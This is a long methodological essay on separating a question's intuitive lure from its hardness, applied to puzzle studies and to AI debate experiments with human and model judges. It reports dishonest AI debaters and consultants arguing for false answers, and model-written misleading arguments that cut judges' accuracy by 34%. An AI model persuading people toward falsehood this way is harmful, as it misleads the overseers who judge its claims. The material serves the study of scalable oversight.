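But the labels were already in the regression as separate predictors. The 67% is therefore the variation between cases that remains after allowing for intuitiveness, and it could come from format, wording, hardness and the model's knowledge of the study. This variation is also very large. If accuracy is 80% on a typical case, it is only 23% on a case with the same label that is one standard deviation harder. Fitting the regression with and without the labels would show how much intuitiveness matters.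 If the variance between cases were 10 without the labels and 6.7 with them, the labels would account for about a third of it.

### When memory supplies the answer

A respondent who remembers a puzzle's solution can seem immune to its lure. To test for this, the experimenter rewrites the puzzle as an unfamiliar story that requires the same reasoning.

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models, each with and without reasoning, on classic probability puzzles and disguised versions of them. The models solved nearly all of the classics in their usual wording, except Simpson's paradox, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. The true effect of memory could be larger, because some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzles despite the disguise. It could also be smaller, because a new story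 may be longer or harder to follow. The researchers left one puzzle out of the comparison because their changes had made it harder.

Their headline result is that the models averaged 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems. This is less useful for measuring pull, because the researchers did not match the two sets for difficulty. *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) gives full solutions to the 20 problems, and some take far more work than others. One problem asks whether a dog is more likely to be bad or to be both bad and well groomed, which takes one line to solve. Another asks how much longer someone who has already waited an hour for a bus should expect to wait, given a small chance of a strike. The answer is about 696 minutes, and finding it requires combining Bayes' theorem with two probability distributions,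 so someone could get it wrong without being tempted by a wrong answer.

At least one of the 20 also has a second reasonable answer. A thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. If Bob saw one particular plant, the other is a petunia with probability 50/100, which is the official answer. If he learned only that at least one was a petunia, the probability that both are is 1/3. A model that answers 1/3 may have interpreted the story differently rather than been misled by a lure. The researchers also marked the counterintuitive set by hand, while a model marked the textbook set and people then reviewed its work. The 37-point gap therefore reflects difficulty, ambiguity and marking as well as pull. Counts of the wrong answers to each problem would help separate these factors.

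Memory can also create a lure. In the classic Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins with probability 2/3. In the researchers' variant, two sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants the "golden sheep", which the host can't tell from the ordinary one. The host randomly opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep and reveals the ordinary one.

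| First door hides | Chance of this | Chance the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

If the contestant has picked the golden sheep, the host has only one sheep left to show. If the contestant has picked the car, the host chooses between the two sheep. The ordinary sheep therefore appears half of the time (1/3 + 1/6), and given that it has appeared, the chance that the golden sheep is behind the first door is

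(1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

So the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", which is the correct answer to the original puzzle. People who have never seen the original would more likely think that two closed doors mean even odds, and answer that switching makes no difference. The same question can have one lure for respondents who know the original and another for those who don't, and counting "switch" and "no difference" answers separately would show which lure led to the wrong answers.

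Other researchers have built test sets on this idea. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes "unpuzzles", which are famous puzzles with a small edit that makes them trivial. In one about 100 lockers, the edit leaves every second door closed, yet Gemini gave the original answer, 10. The puzzle writers were told to check that large models still gave the old solution, so the failure rates on this set overstate how common the problem is. Extended reasoning does not always help. In an example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), the rabbits in a familiar puzzle about population growth are permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning answered that their number stays the same, but a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

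An experimenter can also guess wrongly about what will mislead a model. In another test, Avena and colleagues added a mistaken suggestion to each of their problems. A wrong answer based on a typical human bias lowered accuracy by 11%, and by 7% when it came with a flawed argument written by the researchers. A wrong answer and argument produced by another model lowered it by 34%. Both the answer and the argument were different, so it isn't clear which one made the suggestion so effective.

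### People who have seen the puzzles before

Many people have already seen the well-known reflection puzzles. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, gave the three original questions to 2,272 German-speaking adults. Of those who answered everything, 45% said they had done the puzzles or similar ones before. This group averaged 1.65 correct answers, compared with 1.21 for the rest.

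The experienced group was also younger and better educated, so the gap of almost half a point may not be due to experience alone. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, avoided this problem by following 14,053 online workers over time as they took the test between one and 25 times. Experience seemed to add 0.83 of a correct answer when judged by whether people said they had seen the questions, but each exposure added only 0.024 when measured by actual repeat attempts. People missed 90% of the questions they had missed the time before.

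Most of the discrepancy arises because people who did well on the test were more likely to remember having taken it, and people who took part in many surveys scored higher from their first attempt. Online workers' familiarity with reflection puzzles is therefore not enough to support Attali and Bar-Hillel's suggestion that they did well because they had seen the puzzles before.

Feedback makes a much bigger difference. In one series, Meyer and colleagues told people that the answers were not 10, 100 and 24 and let them try again. Those who returned months later scored 0.40 higher than they had before the feedback. An experimenter who measures hardness with a second-chance test shouldn't then measure pull with the same people.

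Asking respondents whether they recognise a question is still worthwhile, as long as the experimenter doesn't treat the difference between those who do and those who don't as the effect of having seen it before. Randomly giving half the respondents a familiar version and the other half a disguised one measures that effect better.

### Putting the causes into one regression

Once each question has a score for every cause, the experimenter can enter them together. For judge *i* and question *j*,

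log-odds of a wrong answer = *β*₀ + *β*₁ pullⱼ + *β*₂ hardnessⱼ + *β*₃ log(lengthⱼ) + *β*₄ missingᵢⱼ + *β*₅ formatᵢⱼ + *β*₆ seenᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

"Missing" is 1 if the judge failed the quiz on the needed fact, and "seen" is 1 if the judge recognised the question. The term *u*ᵢ accounts for some judges being better than others, and *v*ⱼ accounts for whatever else makes a question difficult. The coefficient *β*₁ estimates how much more often judges go wrong on questions with a stronger pull when the other causes are equal. The pull scores must come from different respondents, or from separate samples of a model judge, because otherwise the same mistakes would appear on both sides of the equation.

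Pull, hardness and length belong to the question, so for these the number of questions matters more than the number of answers. He's 8,000 answers cover only eight counterintuitive and 13 obvious directional findings. If these vary as much as the whole set of 40 did, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is at least

√6.706 × √(1/8 + 1/13) = 1.16

in log-odds. The counterintuitive label would have to change the odds of a correct answer about tenfold to stand out clearly, even if the models answered each question a million times.

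Correlated predictors make this worse, and the *variance inflation factor* measures by how much. It equals 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors explain. If pull and length correlate at 0.9 and nothing else is correlated, *R*² is 0.81 and the factor is 5.3. Forty such questions then give about as much information about the separate effect of pull as eight questions on which pull and length are uncorrelated.

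Stieger and Reips had factors as high as 17.7, because age, marital status and having children tend to go together. They therefore added a *dominance analysis*, which averages how much each predictor contributes across every possible combination of the others. It attributed 4.6% of the variation in scores to education and 3.1% to previous experience. This method divides credit for prediction fairly, but it can't identify causes. If pull and length were perfectly correlated and only pull affected the judges, the analysis would still give pull and length half the credit each.

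Kaiser and colleagues avoided the problem by generating puzzles with every combination of settings, so that length and difficulty were uncorrelated. Nobody can generate conceptual physics questions that way, but an experimenter can write several versions of each one, such as a short and a long text, each with and without the needed fact. Comparing versions of the same question cancels out *v*ⱼ, along with every property the versions share. An experimenter would learn far more about length and missing knowledge from forty questions in four versions each than from 160 unrelated questions. The effect of pull is harder to estimate this way, because it requires versions that remove the lure without changing the hardness.

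## Using both scores to read debate experiments

Pull and hardness scores can help show whether a debate got judges to give up an answer they believed or helped them work through a difficult problem. No experiment has yet cleanly separated these effects, but two experiments have compared judges who started with different beliefs.

### A hundred claims about ten technologies

Carro and colleagues chose 10 technologies that they expected most people to know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and images of black holes. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then 10 pairs of more specific statements. The true general statement about supersonic aircraft is that people have built them, and the false one is that they haven't. In one specific pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and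 the false one is that it funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will probably prefer the false statement.

Each of the 507 participants took part in one of five experiments. They first chose a general statement, which divided them into those with a true general belief and those with a false one. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the main experiment, 92 people read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

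In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single adviser, who argued for an assigned statement. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same technology. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before the debate. The 58.4% isn't reliably above chance, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to related questions.

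### Guessing or opposed beliefs

With two options, a starting accuracy of 41.3% means that *K* − *M*, the share of judges who know the answer minus the share who are misled, is −0.17, but it doesn't determine either share separately. If all 92 judges had guessed, a result at least this far from 50% would occur in about one sample in eight. The judges in the other four experiments answered questions from the same set and started between 50.5% and 52%. From these totals alone, one could reasonably think that nearly everyone was guessing.

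The judges' general beliefs suggest otherwise. Two of the other experiments matched the main one up to the second answer, and judges discussed the question only after that. The table combines all three experiments, with counts calculated from the percentages Carro and colleagues report.

| General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
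| True | 181 | 65% | 70% | 24 of 64 | 14 of 117 |
| False | 143 | 28% | 44% | 34 of 103 | 11 of 40 |
| All | 324 | 48% | 59% | 58 of 167 | 25 of 157 |

Before the debate, judges with a false general belief were right 28% of the time, so *K* − *M* was −0.44. At least 44% of them were therefore misled, and more if any of them knew the answer. For judges with a true general belief, *K* − *M* was 0.29. Accuracy across both groups was close to 50% because one group scored below 50% and the other above it.

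These claims were therefore counterintuitive, on average, for the group with false beliefs. But the survey may have caused some of this effect. Someone who had only guessed that supersonic aircraft never worked might then have chosen the matching specific statement to be consistent. Asking half of the participants the specific question first would test this.

Overall starting accuracy also depends on the ratio of judges with true beliefs to judges with false beliefs. The researchers wanted groups of similar size, so they randomly removed judges from the larger one where necessary. If the ratio had been four to one, with the same accuracy within each group, overall starting accuracy would have been 57%.

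The experiment had too few judges to estimate a separate pull score for each claim. The main experiment had fewer judges than claims, and even the combined data have only about three judges per claim. Some claims about a technology may be much more tempting than others, but finding out which would take a separate survey.

The questions were designed to vary little in hardness. Carro and colleagues describe them as structurally simple, with the difficulty coming from specialised content. In the debate about supersonic flights, the honest debater said in the first round that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A judge who believed this needed almost no further reasoning. But the dishonest debater denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and the judge couldn't look it up. The questions therefore combined missing knowledge with an intuitive pull that depended on the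 judge's beliefs, and we can learn little from them about how well debate works when a question requires long or difficult reasoning.

### Corrections and losses

The combined gain is 10 percentage points, smaller than the 16 in the main experiment but based on more people. Debate corrected 58 wrong answers and made 25 right ones wrong. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

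Judges with false general beliefs gained 16 points and those with true beliefs gained 6. Carro and colleagues caution that the first group had more room to improve, and this seems to explain the whole difference, because debate corrected 33% of the wrong answers in that group and 38% in the other. A false general belief also seemed to make judges more likely to abandon right answers. Judges who held one abandoned 28% of them, compared with 12% in the other group.

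A group of judges whose accuracy starts well below 50% can score higher just by becoming confused. Suppose 28 of 100 judges are right before a debate, and the debate leaves 60% of them so unsure that they pick an answer at random. About 22 wrong answers become right and about 8 right answers become wrong, so 41 or 42 judges end up right, although nobody has learned anything. The debate has corrected 30% of the wrong answers and made 30% of the right ones wrong.

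The rates for judges with false general beliefs, 33% and 28%, are close enough that confusion could explain much of their gain. But seven of their 11 lost answers came from one of the three experiments, so the loss rate may be too high by chance. Confusion can't explain the rates of 38% and 12% among judges with true general beliefs. The evidence that debate leads people towards the truth is therefore much stronger for judges whose general beliefs were already true.

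With consultancy, judges corrected 16 of their 39 wrong answers (41%) and abandoned 18 of their 41 right ones (44%). They didn't correct a larger share of wrong answers with debate. Debate's advantage was that judges kept more of their right answers, presumably because a debater defended them.

Judges' confidence ratings are of limited use. Judges who were less sure before the debate gained about 4 points more than those who were surer, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The published tables average confidence over right and wrong answers together, so confidence-weighted error can't be calculated from them, though the underlying data are public. After the debate, confidence was a moderately useful guide to whether an answer was right. Judges were right on 74% of the answers they rated at least 75 for confidence, compared with 61% of all answers.

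### Judges with strong views on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and picked 68 as judges: 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed 121 claims as true or false, before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant.

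The judges' general views hardly affected their starting accuracy. In the debate sessions, those with mainstream views began at 64.2% and sceptics at 62.0%, and both groups gained 7 points. This is partly because a person who distrusts masks can accept a claim such as "homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks" as easily as one who trusts them. In the COVID-19 study, a judge's scepticism therefore does very little to predict which claims that judge will be inclined to get wrong. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, wrote each false statement to fit a false general belief, so judges who held the belief tended to get the statement wrong.

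A judge's starting confidence in the particular answer is more informative. The table shows how often judges changed their answers, by how confident they were at the start.

| Starting confidence | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy | Right answers lost, debate | Right answers lost, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 62% | 54% | 12% | 41% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50% | 47% | 20% | 36% |
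| Strong (70–100) | 33% | 42% | 13% | 27% |

Debate again kept more right answers than consultancy at every level, but the differences in how many wrong answers the two methods corrected could all be due to chance. Debate corrected wrong answers less often when judges were more confident in them, as we would expect if it were less effective against a strong pull toward the wrong answer. But debate still corrected 33% of the wrong answers that judges were sure of and lost only 13% of the right ones, so confusion alone can't explain those corrections.

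High confidence may also reflect a judge's general tendency to be confident more than how tempting the claim is. Centring each judge's ratings would help separate the two, but there were fewer than four debate sessions per claim, which is too few to score individual claims.

The comparison between debate and consultancy has a further weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then selected 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which could explain some of the 10-point difference in final accuracy.

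### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also tested language models as judges. Before a debate, five commercial models with no assigned belief answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly, which left few wrong answers for debate to correct. Debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

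To create more disagreement, the researchers told each model to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | Told to hold the true belief | Told to hold the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
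| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

The low starting figures in the last column mostly measure how well the models followed instructions, rather than an extremely strong pull. The same models could answer most of these questions correctly when nobody assigned them a belief. The prompt told them to respond from the assigned perspective, ignore their general knowledge, and change their minds only if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed results may partly reflect how each model balanced these instructions. A model that stays in character can give the same answers as one that is misled, as with the models that imitated people on reflection tests.

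An assigned outlook doesn't always lower accuracy. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, the judges reached up to 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 69.8% without a persona.

Three small open models had a different problem, in that their answers depended on the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% before the debate to 48% after it. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first, but only 27% when it came second. An experimenter who saw only the average might have concluded that the dishonest debater was persuasive.

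### Other debate studies

No debate study published so far appears to have scored its questions for both pull and hardness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes close to scoring one of the two. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, another agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The paper uses each model's success rate when solving the tasks alone as a stand-in for difficulty, but that rate combines pull with hardness.

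Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of models, where judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The judge models had also attempted the tasks themselves, so a rough measure of pull would be easy to add. On the visual puzzles, an experimenter could check how often the judge's own wrong answer matches the solution it is judging. If the judge mainly approves wrong solutions that it would have produced itself, a likely cause is that the same wrong answer attracts both models.

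Other studies record different things. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measures what the debaters believed about moral and other subjective questions with no agreed correct answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) examines 953 human verdicts and classifies the causes of 161 wrong ones, including inattention, invalid logic and confusing debates. The researchers assigned those causes after the verdicts. A transcript can show that a judge overlooked a quotation, but it is a poor guide to how tempting the false answer was before the debate.

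### Questions chosen because a judge missed them

An experimenter looking for counterintuitive questions might ask a judge 1,000 two-answer questions and keep the ones the judge gets wrong. If the judge is only guessing, that leaves about 500 questions. If it guesses again on those 500, it will get about 250 right, so its accuracy will rise from 0% to 50% without a debate.

This is an example of *regression to the mean*: a result chosen for being extreme is usually less extreme the next time, because luck helped to produce it. If *p* is the judge's chance of answering a given question correctly, the expected accuracy on a second attempt at the missed questions is

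average of *p*(1 − *p*) / average of (1 − *p*)

where both averages are over all the original questions.

Suppose a judge answers 100 questions on which it guesses (*p* = 0.5) and 100 on which it is strongly drawn to the wrong answer (*p* = 0.1). It misses about 50 of the first group and 90 of the second. If it tries those 140 questions again, it gets about 25 + 9 = 34 right, or 24%. If a debate then raised accuracy to 40%, the real gain would be 16 points, but an experimenter who assumed a starting accuracy of zero would report a gain of 40 points.

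Stricter selection helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the experimenter keeps only questions that the judge misses five times in a row, about 3 of the guessing questions and 59 of the tempting ones remain. The judge would still answer about 12% of these correctly on a sixth attempt.

As when identifying a lure, the remedy is to select questions with one sample and measure the baseline with another, using either a different group of people or new answers from the model. A model at temperature zero needs more care because it may repeat even a slight preference every time. Adding the debate transcript changes the prompt, which may be enough to change the model's answer. Rewording the question or swapping the order of the options in the second baseline will reveal some of the answers that change this easily.

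The same problem appears when researchers analyse only the judges who started out wrong. Those judges can't get worse, so any change looks like progress. Researchers can avoid this by reporting how many judges switched from right to wrong alongside how many switched from wrong to right.

### Debating an answer that tempts nobody

A debate can fail to test even a well-measured pull. On the invented question A, 20% of people know the answer, 40% believe the lure and the rest guess. If the debate is between the correct answer and the lure, judges start at 40% accuracy. If the dishonest debater instead defends an unpopular option, the people who believed the lure can no longer choose it. Assuming they split evenly between the two available answers, judges start at 60%.

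If the false answer in a debate isn't the one that misled people, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% would look like a success on a counterintuitive question, even though the honest debater never had to argue against the misleading answer. Kenton and colleagues ran this risk because they chose false answers at random.

Carro and colleagues wrote their own false statements and matched them to the true ones in length and detail. They didn't ask laypeople what they would have answered without the options. Asked about American policy towards supersonic flight, for example, many people might have said the tickets were too expensive. A true-or-false format like the one Rahman and colleagues used partly avoids this problem because it offers only one wrong response, but people may reject a true claim for several reasons, and the dishonest debater may argue for one that few judges share.

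Collecting free-form answers first, as is done for a model's baseline, also avoids the problem with human judges. If no wrong answer is common, the question has little pull toward a wrong answer and belongs with the controls.

### Panels that share a lure

A panel of judges seems like an obvious protection against individual mistakes. If seven judges vote independently and each has a probability *p* of being right, the probability that at least four are right is

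35*p*⁴(1 − *p*)³ + 21*p*⁵(1 − *p*)² + 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷

At *p* = 0.4, this comes to 0.29. At *p* = 0.6, it is 0.71. Larger panels widen the gap.

| Judges on the panel | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 29% | 71% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |

The judges here don't influence each other, but they all face the same question. If a tempting wrong answer makes each judge more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

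To predict whether voting will help, an experimenter needs the judges' accuracy on each question, not just their average over many questions. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time on average. If they have a 60% chance on every question, a panel of seven will reach 71%. But if they have a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, the panel will get 99.7% of the first half and 12.6% of the second, or 56% overall, which is worse than a single judge.

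Carro and colleagues got their highest human accuracy by combining judges' answers through voting. After the experiments, they formed 72 groups of three from judges who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 46% and 65%, and the increase after the debate amounts to two more correct groups.

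Most of that improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. After the debate, individual judges in the combined data were right 59% of the time. Three independent judges at that level would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the researchers observed. Voting added only about 4 points, and with 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points.

The results by belief fit the idea that majority voting amplifies a lean that group members share. Before the debate, when most members of a group held a false general belief, the majority was right 19% of the time, compared with 28% for individuals with false beliefs. Debate raised the majority's accuracy in these groups to 42%, so it was still usually wrong. In groups where most members held a true general belief, the majority's accuracy rose from 67% to 83%.

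Enlarging the researchers' model panels from three judges to seven did not reliably help. When the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a simple vote after the debate was right 54% of the time with three judges and 56% with seven. In each panel, the judges told to hold one belief outnumbered those told to hold the other by one, and the vote usually went with the majority. Seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas improved from 58% to 64% after discussion, while panels of identical judges didn't improve. Because the mixed panels varied both models and personas, it isn't clear which helped. Mixing judges protects against a lure only if some of them aren't susceptible to it, which a baseline for each judge would show in advance.

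### An invented experiment with four kinds of question

Suppose an experimenter uses separate respondents to score a large set of two-answer questions for pull and hardness, then picks an equal number of each of four kinds. The dishonest debater always defends the most common wrong answer. The table gives accuracy before the debate, and accuracy after it in two possible outcomes, X and Y. All the numbers are invented.

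| Pull | Hardness | Before | After, outcome X | After, outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Low | High | 52% | 60% | 85% |
| High | Low | 30% | 70% | 42% |
| High | High | 28% | 35% | 38% |
| Average | | 49% | 64% | 64% |

The overall result is the same in both outcomes, a gain of 15 points, but the experimenter should draw opposite lessons from them.

In outcome X, two-thirds of the gain comes from questions that have a tempting wrong answer but are easy to work out, like the price puzzle. The honest debater can apparently get judges to give up a tempting wrong answer when the correct one is simple to check. Judges still struggle with hard questions, whether or not a wrong answer is tempting. The experimenter should work on the debate format, perhaps by having debaters break a long argument into steps that a judge can check one at a time.

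In outcome Y, debate works well on hard questions without a lure, which suggests that judges can follow the reasoning when they don't already favour an answer. Debate helps much less on questions with a lure, even easy ones. Breaking the argument into smaller steps probably won't help much with those questions. The experimenter might instead have judges write down what would change their minds, or have the honest debater explain why the lure looks right before refuting it.

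On questions with low pull and low hardness, judges' accuracy rises by only 5 points in both outcomes, but it could have risen by at most 15. Dividing each gain by the share of answers that were wrong at the start makes the comparison fairer. Debate removes a third of the errors on these questions. In outcome X, it removes 57% of the errors on questions with high pull and low hardness, and 17% of the errors on questions with low pull and high hardness. In outcome Y, it removes 17% and 69%, respectively.

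The averages in such a table are imprecise when there are few questions of each kind. If gains typically vary by about 20 points between questions of the same kind, the average for 10 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points. With 40 questions of each kind, the margin is about 6 points.

The rise from 30% to 42% in outcome Y could also come from confusion, because both figures are below 50%. If the debate had simply confused 60% of the judges into picking at random, accuracy would have risen by the same amount. Counting the changes in both directions would help the experimenter tell whether this happened. Out of 100 judges, random picking would correct about 21 of the 70 wrong answers and lose about 9 of the 30 right ones, which is 30% of each group. If the debate instead corrected 14 wrong answers and lost 2 right ones, accuracy would still be 42%, but judges would have abandoned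 20% of their wrong answers and only 7% of their right ones. That difference would be some evidence that the honest debater's argument was working.
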